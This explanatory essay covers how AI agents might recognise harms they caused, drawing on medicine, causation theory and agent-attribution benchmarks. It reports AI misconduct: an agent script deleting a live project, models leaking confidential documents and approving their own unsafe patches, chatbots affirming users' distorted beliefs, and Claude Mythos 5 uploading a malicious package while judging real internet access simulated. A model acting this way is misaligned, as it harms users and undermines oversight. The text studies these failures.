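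In a long conversation, the model has more evidence because it can compare the user's latest messages with the first ones. A suspicion about one colleague may have become a plot involving the police, or the user may have stopped mentioning friends. Most of the conversations that distorted a user's view of reality escalated, often over dozens of exchanges, so a monitor that read each message separately could miss the pattern. The model should compare its own replies in the same way, because it may have supplied the certainty that the user now repeats.

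### Why approval is a poor measure

Chatbot companies already collect simple feedback through the thumbs-up button. Sharma and colleagues looked at a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, and found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline.

A thumbs-up records whether someone liked a reply when they read it, which is before the reply causes any harm. A frightened person may be relieved when the model agrees that the neighbours are spying on them. Someone who has just received a ready-made message to an ex-partner may think it's perfect, then change their mind after the ex-partner replies.

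Ratings also affect how models behave later. Companies often train a "preference model" to predict which replies people will like, then use its scores to train the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. It still sometimes scored the reply with more potential for disempowerment higher. If training rewards such replies, the chatbot may learn to give more of them.

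The researchers also consider a more charitable reading, that some people may really want to hand over a decision, much as a patient may prefer to leave a choice to the doctor. A conversation with the potential for harm doesn't necessarily cause any, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. The result is therefore enough to show that a high rating can't be used as evidence that a conversation was safe, but not that users like being harmed.

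Complaints deserve more weight than praise. The 49 favourable submissions about mesh were presumably sincere, but they aren't evidence that the other women were well. Similarly, a thousand satisfied users don't make one user's report of harm less likely to be true.

### What a questionnaire for chatbot users would require

A closer equivalent of the session questionnaire would ask about the person's life rather than the chatbot. It could ask how they had slept, whether they had seen friends, and how they were managing at work. The company would have to ask the same questions at regular intervals and link each person's answers over time.

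The company would also need to know how a user's mood normally changes over time, which is harder to establish for chatbots than for therapy. A client starts therapy on a known date, usually in distress, and hopes to recover. A chatbot user may want help with a spreadsheet in March and with a divorce in June. There is no reason to expect their mood to improve steadily in between, and if it falls in June, the divorce is a more likely cause than the chatbot. The company might have to follow thousands of people who use chatbots for personal problems before it could recognize an unusual decline.

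Detectors of rare problems also raise many false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 90% of conversations with severe reality distortion potential and wrongly flags 1% of the others. At the rate in Anthropic's study, it would raise about 15 false alarms for each correct one. Predicting rare events over short periods is even harder. *Suicide risk assessment* gives a modelled example for patients who have recently left psychiatric care. Over a year, there are about 77 false alarms for each correct prediction of suicide, and over a single day there are at least 4,600. A company therefore shouldn't expect to predict from one ordinary conversation who will be in danger the next day. A chatbot should still respond when somebody says they are in danger now, since that requires no prediction.

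An alert also needs to lead to useful action. The model could stop confirming the user's theory and suggest that the user talk to someone they trust. In serious cases, it might pass the conversation to a trained person, which costs money and requires rules about when a stranger may read it. De Jong's findings suggest that staff who receive such alerts will need clear instructions.

Repeatedly asking people about their mood creates a considerable privacy risk. Their answers, linked to a name and a record of conversations, amount to a mental-health file held by a technology company. The file could leak, or a court could demand it. Anthropic protected users by working with summaries of single conversations, but this makes it impossible to check on a particular person later. Inferring people's mood from their messages without asking would annoy them less, but it would arguably be a worse intrusion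 because they might not know it was happening.

People also get tired of questionnaires. De Wilde Brand and colleagues interviewed ten patients who had been treated for borderline personality disorder. One said that after enough years in psychiatry you could dream the questions, and that it was easy to click them away. That patient preferred the interview that a research assistant from outside the treatment team carried out every three months. Another patient's interview results revealed self-injury that the patient and therapist had never discussed. It may help if someone other than the helper asks the questions, so a chatbot company might do better to ask them outside the chat.

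It would make sense to start with volunteers who regularly use a chatbot for personal problems. For other users, a chatbot with memory could ask only one follow-up question. If it helped someone write a difficult message to their sister last week, it could ask how the sister took it. Sharma and colleagues could count regret only when a user mentioned it, and a question like this would give more people a reason to. The question wouldn't reach users who never came back. The company could write to them, but many people would find that more intrusive than a question in the chat.

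## Deciding whether one's own action caused the harm

Suppose the user answers that the sister was furious. The agent's message may have upset her, or she may have been angry for months. After finding a harm, the agent still has to judge what caused it, and it can err in either direction. If it blames itself for everything, people waste time on false confessions. If it overlooks its own part, it may try to help and make things worse. Doctors make this second mistake often enough to have a name for it, the prescribing cascade, in which a doctor mistakes a drug's side effect for a new illness and prescribes another drug to treat it.

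### Treating a side effect as a new illness

Paula Rochon and Jerry Gurwitz, two specialists in the care of older people, introduced the term "prescribing cascade" in 1995. In a prescribing cascade, a doctor mistakes a drug's side effect for a new illness and prescribes a second drug to treat it.

*Reducing prescribing cascades* gives a standard example. A patient takes diltiazem, a heart and blood-pressure drug, and develops swollen ankles. Diltiazem commonly causes this swelling, but it looks like the fluid buildup of heart failure, so the doctor adds furosemide to remove the fluid. The patient now takes a second drug, which they may not need and which has its own risks. Some cascades are circular. The stomach drug pantoprazole can reduce iron absorption, so the patient takes iron tablets, which cause nausea, for which a doctor may prescribe pantoprazole.

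A cascade can also end in something other than a prescription. *Appropriateness over Numbers* mentions a dementia drug that slowed a patient's heart, which led doctors to fit a pacemaker. That cascade would not appear in the pharmacy's records. In nursing homes, staff may attribute hitting and biting to dementia, but Morris and colleagues point out that they can be a resident's response to unwanted care.

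A coding agent can do the same thing. Suppose it changes a program's stored date format, and an hour later a monthly report fails because it can't read the new dates. The agent treats this as a fault in the report and adds code that converts the dates back. Then an invoice program that uses the report's output starts printing the wrong month, and the agent patches that too. Each repair works, but the program now contains two patches that exist only because of the first change, and undoing that change later will break both.

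The nearest measurement comes from ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix several bugs in one project. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reports that agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each bug from a correct copy of the project, but 36.5% when they inherited the project as earlier work had left it. The inherited state accounted for 48% of the later failures. These results show that earlier changes cause later problems, but they don't measure how often an agent mistakes those problems for somebody else's bugs.

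An international panel has listed 65 prescribing cascades that doctors should look out for. In *Prescribing cascades* (Rochon, O'Mahony and colleagues, 2025), members of the panel defend the list against a critic who doubted that the concept was needed. They agree that the list will never be complete and that a second drug is sometimes the right choice, because the first one does more good than harm. Before prescribing, they want doctors to ask whether the new drug treats a side effect of an old one, whether the patient could stop the old one or take less of it, and whether the benefits of continuing outweigh the risks. An agent could ask the same questions about each bug before fixing it. In the example, the agent would have checked its own recent changes before it touched the report, and probably changed the date format back.

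### The Naranjo scale

It is hard to tell whether a drug caused a symptom. In 1981 Naranjo and colleagues published a scale of ten questions for judging this, and hospitals still use it. Each answer of "don't know" scores zero points.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Have earlier reports established that the drug does this? | +1 | 0 |
| Did the event come after the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| Did the patient improve after stopping the drug or taking an antidote? | +1 | 0 |
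| Did the reaction return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 |
| Could something else have caused the reaction on its own? | −1 | +2 |
| Did the reaction return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 |
| Did tests find the drug in the body at a toxic level? | +1 | 0 |
| Did the reaction get worse with a higher dose, or milder with a lower one? | +1 | 0 |
| Had the patient reacted in a similar way to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 |
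| Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 |

A total of 9 or more means the drug "definitely" caused the reaction, 5 to 8 means it "probably" did, 1 to 4 means it "possibly" did, and 0 or less means the link is "doubtful".

The patient with swollen ankles starts at 3. Diltiazem is known to cause swelling (+1), the swelling came after the drug (+2), and a doctor can see and measure it (+1), but heart failure could also explain it (−1). If a heart scan rules out heart failure, the −1 becomes +2 and the total rises to 6. If the swelling goes down when the patient stops diltiazem (+1) and returns when they restart it (+2), the total reaches 9.

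Improvement after stopping the drug earns only one point because it is weak evidence, since many symptoms go away by themselves. A symptom that returns when the patient restarts the drug is much harder to explain as coincidence. But restarting a drug that caused a severe allergic reaction could kill the patient, so doctors often skip this test, even though it is the most informative.

A coding agent can test whether it caused a harm more easily than a doctor can. It can undo its change to the date format, check whether the report works, put the change back, and check whether the report fails again. Doing this on a copy of the project takes minutes and puts nobody at risk.

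The scale made its first users more consistent. Two physicians and four pharmacists judged 63 suspected reactions, and any two of them agreed on 38% to 63% of cases without the scale and 83% to 92% with it. Kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.21–0.40 to 0.69–0.86.

Later raters did worse. When Gallagher and colleagues (2011) had seven assessors apply the scale to 40 hospital cases, kappa was only 0.45. They also found that the scale hardly ever produced a rating of "definite", which is unsurprising because doctors rarely restart the drug or measure its level in the blood. *Research on prescribing cascades*, a review of the field, states that no recognised method exists for determining whether a medicine caused a symptom. That seems too strong, given how widely the scale is used, but the scale hasn't settled the matter. Even high agreement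 wouldn't show that the ratings were accurate, since all seven assessors could make the same mistake.

### Unwanted events in psychotherapy

A therapist has even less to go on, because a blood test can't measure therapy as it can a drug, and a patient can't undo a realisation about their marriage. The psychiatrist Michael Linden (2013) proposed a procedure that puts off the question of cause.

The therapist first lists every unwanted event since therapy started, such as new symptoms, trouble at work or a separation, whether or not it seems related to the therapy. The therapist then describes the circumstances of each event and rates its connection with the treatment on a five-point scale from "unrelated" to "definitely related". If the treatment caused an event, the therapist also asks whether the treatment was correct. The event is a side effect if it was and a result of malpractice if it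 wasn't.

Schermuly-Haupt, Linden and Rush (2018) interviewed 100 therapists about one patient each. The therapists listed unwanted events in 98 patients, 372 in total, but side effects, meaning harms caused by the therapy, in only 43 patients. The list of unwanted events is rightly much longer than the list of side effects. A therapist who recorded only side effects would have to decide what caused an event before describing it, and could leave out awkward events without noticing.

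The therapist who gave the treatment still has to judge whether it caused the harm, and can't check that judgement by doing something like stopping a drug. There is no reason to expect raters to agree more than they do about drugs. But the order of the steps is worth copying. An agent could list everything that went wrong during a task before it considers which of those things it caused, so that a person can check the items it dismissed.

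### When two causes would each have been enough

Lawyers and philosophers start from the "but-for" test, which says that an action caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without the action. Without the agent's script, the live project would still exist, so the script caused the loss.

The but-for test fails when two causes would each have been enough. Suppose two agents on the same server both run a clean-up command at two in the morning that deletes the same folder of reports. The folder would still have been deleted if only one of them had run the command, so under the test neither agent caused the loss, which can't be right.

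The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl repaired the test by also allowing changes to other facts. The 2005 version of their definition describes a situation as a set of variables connected by equations, such as "the folder is gone if either agent ran its command". An action is a cause of the outcome if, under some altered setting of the other variables, the outcome depends on the action. Suppose the second agent had not run its command. The folder would then disappear if the first agent ran its command and survive if it didn't, so the first agent's command is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is the second's.

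Allowing any alteration would make almost everything a cause, so the definition also requires that the altered setting neither bring about the harm by itself nor stop the action from producing it. It also excludes anything superfluous from the cause. Halpern's stricter later version lets the other variables be held only at their actual values. Under that version, the two commands together are the cause of the loss, and each is part of that cause.

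Hana Chockler and Halpern (2004) then added a measure of how responsible each cause is. The degree of responsibility is 1/(1+k), where k is the smallest number of other variables that have to change before the outcome depends on the action. Something that isn't a cause has a responsibility of 0. If the action passes the plain but-for test, k is 0 and responsibility is 1. For each of the two agents with the clean-up commands, k is 1 and responsibility is 1/2. Their example is an election won 11 votes to 0. Five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6.

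These numbers don't have to add up to 1. If three agents each delete one of three backups, and any one backup would have saved the data, then each deletion passes the but-for test and each agent has a responsibility of 1. The measure also leaves out what an agent knew, which Chockler and Halpern cover with a separate measure called blame. Responsibility also falls as more agents join in, even if each of them does the same thing. An agent shouldn't use that as an excuse, because any responsibility above zero means its action was a cause, which is enough for it to own the harm.

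All of this requires knowing the equations. That is easy in the case of a folder and two commands, but not in the case of a furious sister, because nobody knows how she would have reacted to a different message.

### Harm compared with what?

Even when it's clear that an action made a difference, the size of the harm depends on what would have happened otherwise. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turn this into a formula in *Counterfactual harm*. They start with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A gentle treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. A risky treatment cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, because half of the 40% not cured by the gentle treatment recover on their own. But everyone who dies after the gentle treatment would have died without it, while half of the people killed by the risky treatment would have lived.

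The formula compares the actual result with the result of some "default" action:

harm = Σ P(y′) × max(0, U(y′) − U(y))

Here y is what happened, y′ is something that could have happened under the default, and U is how good each result is for the person affected. P(y′) is the probability of y′, given what is known about what did happen. Because of the maximum, only cases in which the person would have been better off count as harm. If a patient's survival is worth 1 and death 0, the harm to a patient who died after the risky treatment is 0.5, because there was an even chance that they would have lived untreated. For a patient who died after the gentle treatment, the harm is 0. The average harm across everyone who gets the risky treatment is 0.1.

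Survival rates alone can't reveal this difference. Someone has to know how the treatments work, which is the same requirement as before.

The answer also depends on the default action used for comparison. Richens and colleagues give no general rule for choosing it, but they argue that the question usually implies one. If a doctor should have given the gentle treatment and gave none, the natural default is the gentle treatment, so the doctor may have harmed the patient. If a passer-by with no duty to the patient does nothing, the natural default is doing nothing, and the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues see this flexibility as an advantage, but a sceptic could reply that it lets whoever chooses the default decide whether an action counts as harmful.

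Beckers, Chockler and Halpern define harm using a default level of well-being instead of a default action. Under their definition, an action harms a person if the person ends up below that level and the action was an actual cause, in roughly Halpern and Pearl's sense, of that outcome rather than a better one.

Richens and colleagues respond with an example in which a soldier is drowning and an officer on the river bank could swim out to save him. One enemy marksman will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second marksman kills the soldier. Richens and colleagues conclude that the officer's decision did no harm, because the soldier would have died either way. Under the rival definition, the decision was harmful, because that definition allows us to hold fixed the fact that the first marksman never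 fired, and a rescue would then have worked.

But simple comparison has a similar problem. If Alice robs Bob just before Eve would have done so, Bob is no worse off than he would have been without Alice. To conclude that Alice harmed him, Richens and colleagues also have to hold fixed the fact that Eve didn't rob him. They call the result a path-specific harm and say that whether to use it depends on the question at hand. So both sides hold some facts fixed in some cases, and neither definition determines which facts those should be.

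This matters for agents because we defined self-caused harm as harm that would have been smaller had the agent acted differently, which it could have done in many ways. Comparing with the best possible action would make an agent responsible for every good deed it didn't do. A fairer default is that the agent competently does the job it accepted and leaves everything else alone. If an agent forgets to renew a website's security certificate, it has harmed the site's owner if a user asked it to do the renewal, but not if nobody did, though it would still have been helpful to mention that the certificate was about to expire. In the case of the deleted files, the choice of default makes no difference, because the live project would have survived whether the agent had done nothing or had rebuilt the mirror properly.

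### Predicted and observed effects

People seldom have to work out whether they moved their own arm. According to the "comparator" theory of the sense of agency, the brain uses each command to the muscles to predict what the movement will feel like, then compares that prediction with the actual sensation. The movement feels like one's own when the two match, and as though something else caused it when they don't.

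Some of the evidence comes from an experiment on tickling by Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert (1999). People moved a lever with one hand while a robot copied the movement and stroked their other palm with a piece of foam. The stroke hardly tickled when it followed the hand exactly. It tickled more when the experimenters delayed it by up to a fifth of a second, so that it no longer matched the brain's prediction.

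An agent that writes down the changes it expects and checks them afterwards makes the same comparison. In the deleted-files case, it could have predicted about 7,300 deletions. The script made about 55,550, according to figures from InternetUA and others, so 48,218 deletions, or 87% of the total, were outside the prediction.

The human rule would give the wrong answer here. Under that rule, a mismatch between the expected and actual results is a sign that something else was the cause, so an agent following it would suspect that another program had deleted the 48,218 files. The rule works for arms because a healthy arm nearly always moves as the person intends, whereas a script runs as written, which may be quite different from what its writer intended. The agent on the Google forum whose command "went rogue" seems to have followed the same rule.

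An agent should therefore treat a mismatch only as a reason to look for the cause. In this case the search would have been short, because the script's own log listed the unexplained deletions. A match doesn't rule out that the agent caused harm, since the false homicide tip presumably went through just as the model expected.

### The ten questions and the deleted files

Naranjo's questions can be applied to the same case, with the script as the drug and the loss of the live project as the reaction. The answers are based on the developer's account.

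Deleting through links is a well-known accident (+1). The files disappeared after the script started (+2). The account includes nothing else that could have deleted them (+2). The log and the missing contents of the Git history are objective evidence (+1). The questions about restarting the drug and changing the dose score 0 because nobody reran the script or tried it with more or fewer junctions. The question about earlier reactions also scores 0 because the first ten jobs went well.

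The remaining three questions have no real counterpart here:

- **Stopping the drug:** a deletion doesn't wear off. The question does make sense for a change that can be undone, like the date format.
- **Placebo:** files don't react to what they expect. A person who reads an agent's advice might, so the question could matter for a chatbot.
- **Toxic level in the blood:** no quantity of a delete command is toxic in itself. The closest thing is proof that the command reached the damaged files, which already counts as objective evidence.

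The total is 6, or "probable". That's oddly low for a case where the script kept a list of what it deleted. The scale suits doctors, who can't watch a drug act inside the body and have to infer its effect from timing and comparison. An agent with a log of the mechanism should give that log much more weight than one point.

Testing the script on a folder with one junction might have prevented the loss. Running the same test afterwards could also have raised the score, without any risk as long as the junction led only to worthless files. If those files disappeared, that would add 2. If five junctions led to more losses than one, that would add another 1 and bring the total to 9, or "definite". The test would show only that the script can destroy files through junctions, but together with the log it would leave little doubt that the script did so on the day.

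### Finding the responsible agent in a team

Many systems divide a job among several agents that pass messages to each other. For example, one plans, another searches the web, and a third writes code. When the final answer is wrong, several agents may have made mistakes, and some of those mistakes may not have affected the answer.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, three human experts identified the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This is a but-for test on a single step. The experts didn't rerun anything, so their labels are informed opinions about what would have happened. They spent 84 hours in total on the labels and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own before discussing them.

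Language models then read the logs and tried to name the same agent and step. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for naming the step was right 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs, accuracy in naming the step fell almost to zero. Models named the agent most accurately when shown the entire log, but they generally named the step more accurately when they went through the log one step at a time.

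Results have improved a lot since then, mostly because newer methods trace how information moves through the team. In an example from *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), a program correctly calculates that Braintree and Honolulu are the two birthplaces of US presidents that lie farthest apart. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ends up in the final answer. Several steps contain the wrong town, but only one introduced it. BLADE therefore checks, at each point where one agent uses another's work, whether the agent introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one. It finds the right step in 31.0% of Who&When's failures from a hand-built system and 54.0% of those from automatically generated systems, or about 47% overall.

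*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), whose method also looks for agents stuck in repetitive loops, reports 32.8% and 50.0%. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figures for the full set. Its method draws a graph of which steps relied on which, then follows errors through it. It names the right agent in 72.3% of failures and the right step in 52.7%, and comes within three steps of the right one in 71.7%. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reports a method that beats ten others at finding the exact step while processing far less text, but DeFA isn't among the ten.

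These methods are hard to rank because they use different underlying models, and the model and the way of asking make a large difference by themselves. When Deng and colleagues gave recent models the whole log, they found the exact step in 15% to 18% of cases. Guo and colleagues did much the same with a model built to choose among fixed options, and it found the step in about 42%. In *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which uses only the 126 failures from generated systems, the best entrant found it in 45%. Even the leading methods miss the exact step about half the time.

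Scores are much higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's makers inserted a single error into each of a set of successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. This produced 12,326 failures with a known cause. DeFA finds the right step in 80.3% of the 300 it was tested on, but a planted error may be easier to spot than a natural one. Guo and colleagues also found that in 636 of 811 runs from one system, a progress record left in the data revealed which step had been altered. They removed it before testing, but a method that reads such a record can score well without diagnosing anything.

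A more basic problem is that a failure may have no single decisive step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied agents that handle customer requests for an airline and a shop. They replayed the correct actions from each point in 596 failures to find the moment after which success was no longer possible. Only 66 failures had such a moment. In the rest, the agent gave up while it could still have done the job. By convention, the label for these failures goes near the end of the run, so a rule that always names the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time. On the failures where replay could confirm a decisive step, the same rule does little better than chance.

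Identifying which agent was responsible is easier and often more useful for owning harm, since that agent or its operator has to act. But the answers are wrong in more than a quarter of cases, which is still too often to assign blame automatically. These benchmarks also concern failed tasks, and an agent can complete its task perfectly and still hurt someone in the process. In most of these tests, the judge took none of the actions in the log.

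### Replaying the run with one action changed

Even a careful reading of a log shows only what happened before the failure, not what would have happened otherwise. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that nobody should claim a cause from a log alone. They want researchers to restore the system to the moment before the suspected cause, change only that cause, and let the agent continue.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) built a test around this idea. Agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock records. When an agent fails, another model reads the log, picks a step and proposes a different action. The software repeats the recorded actions up to that step and checks that every response is identical to the original. It then carries out the new action, and the original agent continues from there in five separate runs.

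The agent might have succeeded on a second try anyway, because language models don't always make the same choices. So the software also replays the agent's original action five times from the same point, which Canale and Soulis call a placebo. The score is the success rate with the new action minus the success rate with the old one. On 62 failures, the best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 percentage points, though the differences between models were too small to rank them. There were five failures that no model could repair.

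A successful repair shows that a different action at that step would have helped. It doesn't prove that the run first went wrong there, since a later action can sometimes make up for an earlier mistake.

Harm can also result from two steps that are each harmless alone. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, handles this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. For each step, it averages the difference that adding the step makes across all the orders in which the steps could be added. In an artificial example, the method gave two interacting steps shares of 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant step roughly 0. Unlike degrees of responsibility, these shares add up to the total effect. Shah has tested the method only on artificial examples in which the right answer was known.

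Replay requires restoring the environment exactly as it was, which is easy to get wrong even in a laboratory. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. When they restored several copies of each state without controlling the random numbers, the copies disagreed with each other in 17 of the 24 cases at a 5% tool failure rate and in 22 at a 20% rate. When they started every copy of a state from the original run's random seed, the copies always agreed with each other but still departed from the original run in 9 cases at the lower rate and 20 at the higher. Comparing the seeded copies only with each other would have missed this error. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tools would fail. Once the experimenters saved that position too, every copy matched.

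Outside a test environment, usually nobody has saved the state. Websites change, other people keep working, and a model that runs on a company's servers may answer the same question differently the next time. Rerunning the actions could also repeat the harm by sending a second payment or another email. *CausalFlow* (2026) reruns steps when it can, for instance when they are pieces of Python code, and otherwise has a model predict what would have happened. Liao and colleagues rely on a model's judgement throughout. This takes fewer resources and is safer than rerunning the actions, but the result is again a model's opinion about a log.

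Replaying the deleted-files case exactly would have required a copy of the project from before the script ran. The developer could have used that copy to undo most of the harm anyway.

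## Why models judge their own actions too kindly

The benchmarks for finding the responsible agent mostly use an outside judge, but an agent that asks whether it caused a harm is judging its own work. Developers often rely on this kind of self-judgement. For example, a coding agent may review its own changes before anyone accepts them, and an assistant may rate the risk of a step it has just taken.

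### The same action, judged in two places

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions and varied where each action appeared. In the baseline format, the action was part of the user's message in a new conversation, usually with no sign of who had produced it. In the "previous turn" format, the action was in the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" format, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply.

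The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In one task, they wrote patches for real bugs in open-source projects and rated each patch's correctness on a ten-point scale, while the projects' own tests showed which patches worked. In another, the researchers hid comments in the code, made to look like a maintainer's, that asked for something insecure. They kept the cases where the model had obeyed, then asked it how risky the patch was and whether to approve it. The computer-use tasks included 200 ready-made scenarios, half with phishing or scam emails, and a simulated company in which an assistant under pressure could forward confidential documents to outsiders.

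The clearest result is that GPT-5's ratings separated its good bug fixes from its bad ones best when it rated them in a new conversation. The measure was AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. GPT-5 scored 0.99 when its patches appeared in a new conversation, 0.92 when they were in its previous turn, and 0.89 when it rated them in the same turn.

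GPT-5 raised its ratings of broken patches more than its ratings of working ones. This is worse than raising every rating equally, because the developer could have offset a uniform two-point increase by raising the pass mark two points.

In one of the settings with planted comments, models were five times more likely to approve an unsafe patch when it appeared as their own work, though this figure isn't an average across the tasks. In the simulated company, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a document leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 after leaking the documents itself. Some ratings swung the other way, but five to ten times less often.

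Telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect. When the researchers kept the action in the user's message and changed only the stated author, the model's average rating usually changed by half a point or less. Placing someone else's work in the model's own turn often had little effect too. Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC on GPT-5's patches was 0.99 whether they appeared in its own turn or in the user's message. The bias was strongest when the model had produced the action itself and the action appeared in the model's own turn.

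This suggests that models recognise their own work without being told. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found one way they might do this. Five chat models answered the same questions, and each was less uncertain about the next word when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The gap was largest when the text appeared in the model's own turn. One of the models showed no such gap before its chat training. When asked, the chat models could also say whether someone else had written part of their reply, but they used a different internal mechanism for that. If leniency depends on the first mechanism, which neither team tested, a label saying "you wrote this" would do little to trigger it.

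The bias isn't universal. When Khullar and colleagues presented essays to ten models as the models' own, seven judged them more harshly on average. The models hadn't written the essays, so this fits the idea that real authorship affects the bias. The researchers also used short, simple tasks, and they don't know what happens to the bias over hundreds of steps or after the software has summarised the context.

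A developer could easily miss the problem by testing self-review on a fixed collection of other people's patches. As Claude Sonnet 4's scores show, an agent may review those almost perfectly and then do much worse when it reviews its own patches.

The researchers varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before it rated the risk of its code. More reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias. It did in some cases, perhaps because the extra text made the whole exchange look less like the model's own output.

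### Errors that models correct only for other people

Reasoning makes more difference to a related failure. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. In the simplest example, the mistake was saying that one plus one is three. The model explained that the answer was two when the mistake was in the user's message, but stopped without correcting it when it was in its own reply.

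Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot, and defines it as follows:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own reply ÷ accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

Suppose a model recovers from 80 errors out of 100 when the user makes them, but from only 28 when they are in its own reply. Its blind spot is the relative drop, 1 − 28/80, or 65%. On tests ranging from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics, 14 open models without special training in reasoning had an average blind spot of 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few commercial models that allow this kind of test, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

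The models had the knowledge to fix these mistakes, since they fixed them for the user. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot even without it. Tsui attributes this to training examples. People write polished example answers, so in most of the ordinary training sets the typical example contained no word like "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. The typical example contained 30 such words in one large set of reasoning examples and 170 in another.

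Reasoning helps here but not with the ratings, probably because the tasks differ. A model partway through a sum can work it out again and get a definite answer. There is more room for opinion when a model rates the risk of a patch it has finished, and more thinking may just produce more reasons for the opinion it already has.

The 64.5% figure is weak evidence of how often agents miss their own mistakes in practice, because Tsui planted the errors. A false statement in a user's message also prompts a reply about it in a way that a half-finished answer doesn't. Some of the gap may therefore arise because models don't check their own answers for errors, rather than because they judge those errors too kindly. Tsui acknowledges that the test can't separate the effect of who made a statement from the effect of where it appears.

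A second test used mistakes that models had made on their own and not corrected. When the same mistakes appeared in a user's message, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, so they clearly knew enough to catch those. For the rest, it is unclear whether the model lacked the knowledge or failed to use it. An instruction to stop and recheck takes little enough effort to be worth adding to an agent's routine, but on this evidence it would catch a modest share of real errors.

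### Whether a model knows what it meant to say

After an agent causes harm, people often want to know whether it meant to. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's models can answer that kind of question about a single word. The model read a sentence and had to say the first word that came to mind, but the experimenter replaced its answer with a random word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

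Lindsey then repeated the test, but while the model was reading the sentence, he added the pattern of internal activity that normally goes with the random word. Claude Opus 4.1 now often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason why it had come to mind. Adding the same pattern later, when the model was reading the question about its intentions, didn't have this effect.

So the model seems to consult some trace of what it was about to say, rather than just rereading the conversation to check whether the word fits. That is a reason to ask it about its intentions. But a false trace was enough to make it claim an intention it never had and give an explanation for it. An agent's explanation of why it deleted a folder could also rest on a false trace, however fluent it is.

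The ability is also unreliable. In a related test, the model had to detect and name a concept planted in its internal activity. Lindsey reports that Claude Opus 4.1 did this in about 20% of trials at the best settings. It never claimed to notice a concept when none had been planted. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also found moderate success and no false alarms in open models.

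Models do even worse with whole pieces of work. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) asked models whether they had written the earlier replies in a conversation or someone had inserted them. On records of bug-fixing work, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim a run as theirs if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 instead disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successes. Some answers also depended on clues unrelated to authorship, such as hidden formatting tags that the test software had left in the text.

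When the researchers just asked models to continue a conversation in which someone had replaced an earlier reply, the models almost never remarked on it. An agent that finds a harmful command in its own transcript will therefore usually assume it ran the command, which is nearly always correct. If someone asks whether it ran the command, its answer may depend partly on how well things turned out, so the log is better evidence.

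### How Claude Mythos 5 read the evidence

These tests are all short, and the most detailed evidence from a long task comes from Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of the break-ins by its models. The company most closely examined Claude Mythos 5, the model that uploaded the malicious package to PyPI. Over more than 1,800 actions, the model saw a great many signs that the prompt was wrong to say it had no internet access, but it kept writing in its reasoning that the internet it had reached was a simulation.

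Anthropic tested whether the model could read those signs correctly. It showed each tool output from the run, by itself, to a separate copy of Mythos 5 and asked whether it looked like it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the task, the model had clearly judged an output to be real only three times, about 1% of its actions. In 72% of cases it had described the output as part of the simulation, and in the other 27% it hadn't considered the question.

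The comparison is a little unfair to the working model. The copies had to answer a question that the working model could ignore, and they hadn't read the earlier context that gave it some reason to expect a simulation. But a model that was just ignoring the question wouldn't have called the outputs simulated 72% of the time. The working model also should have given a statement in the prompt less weight as contrary evidence accumulated.

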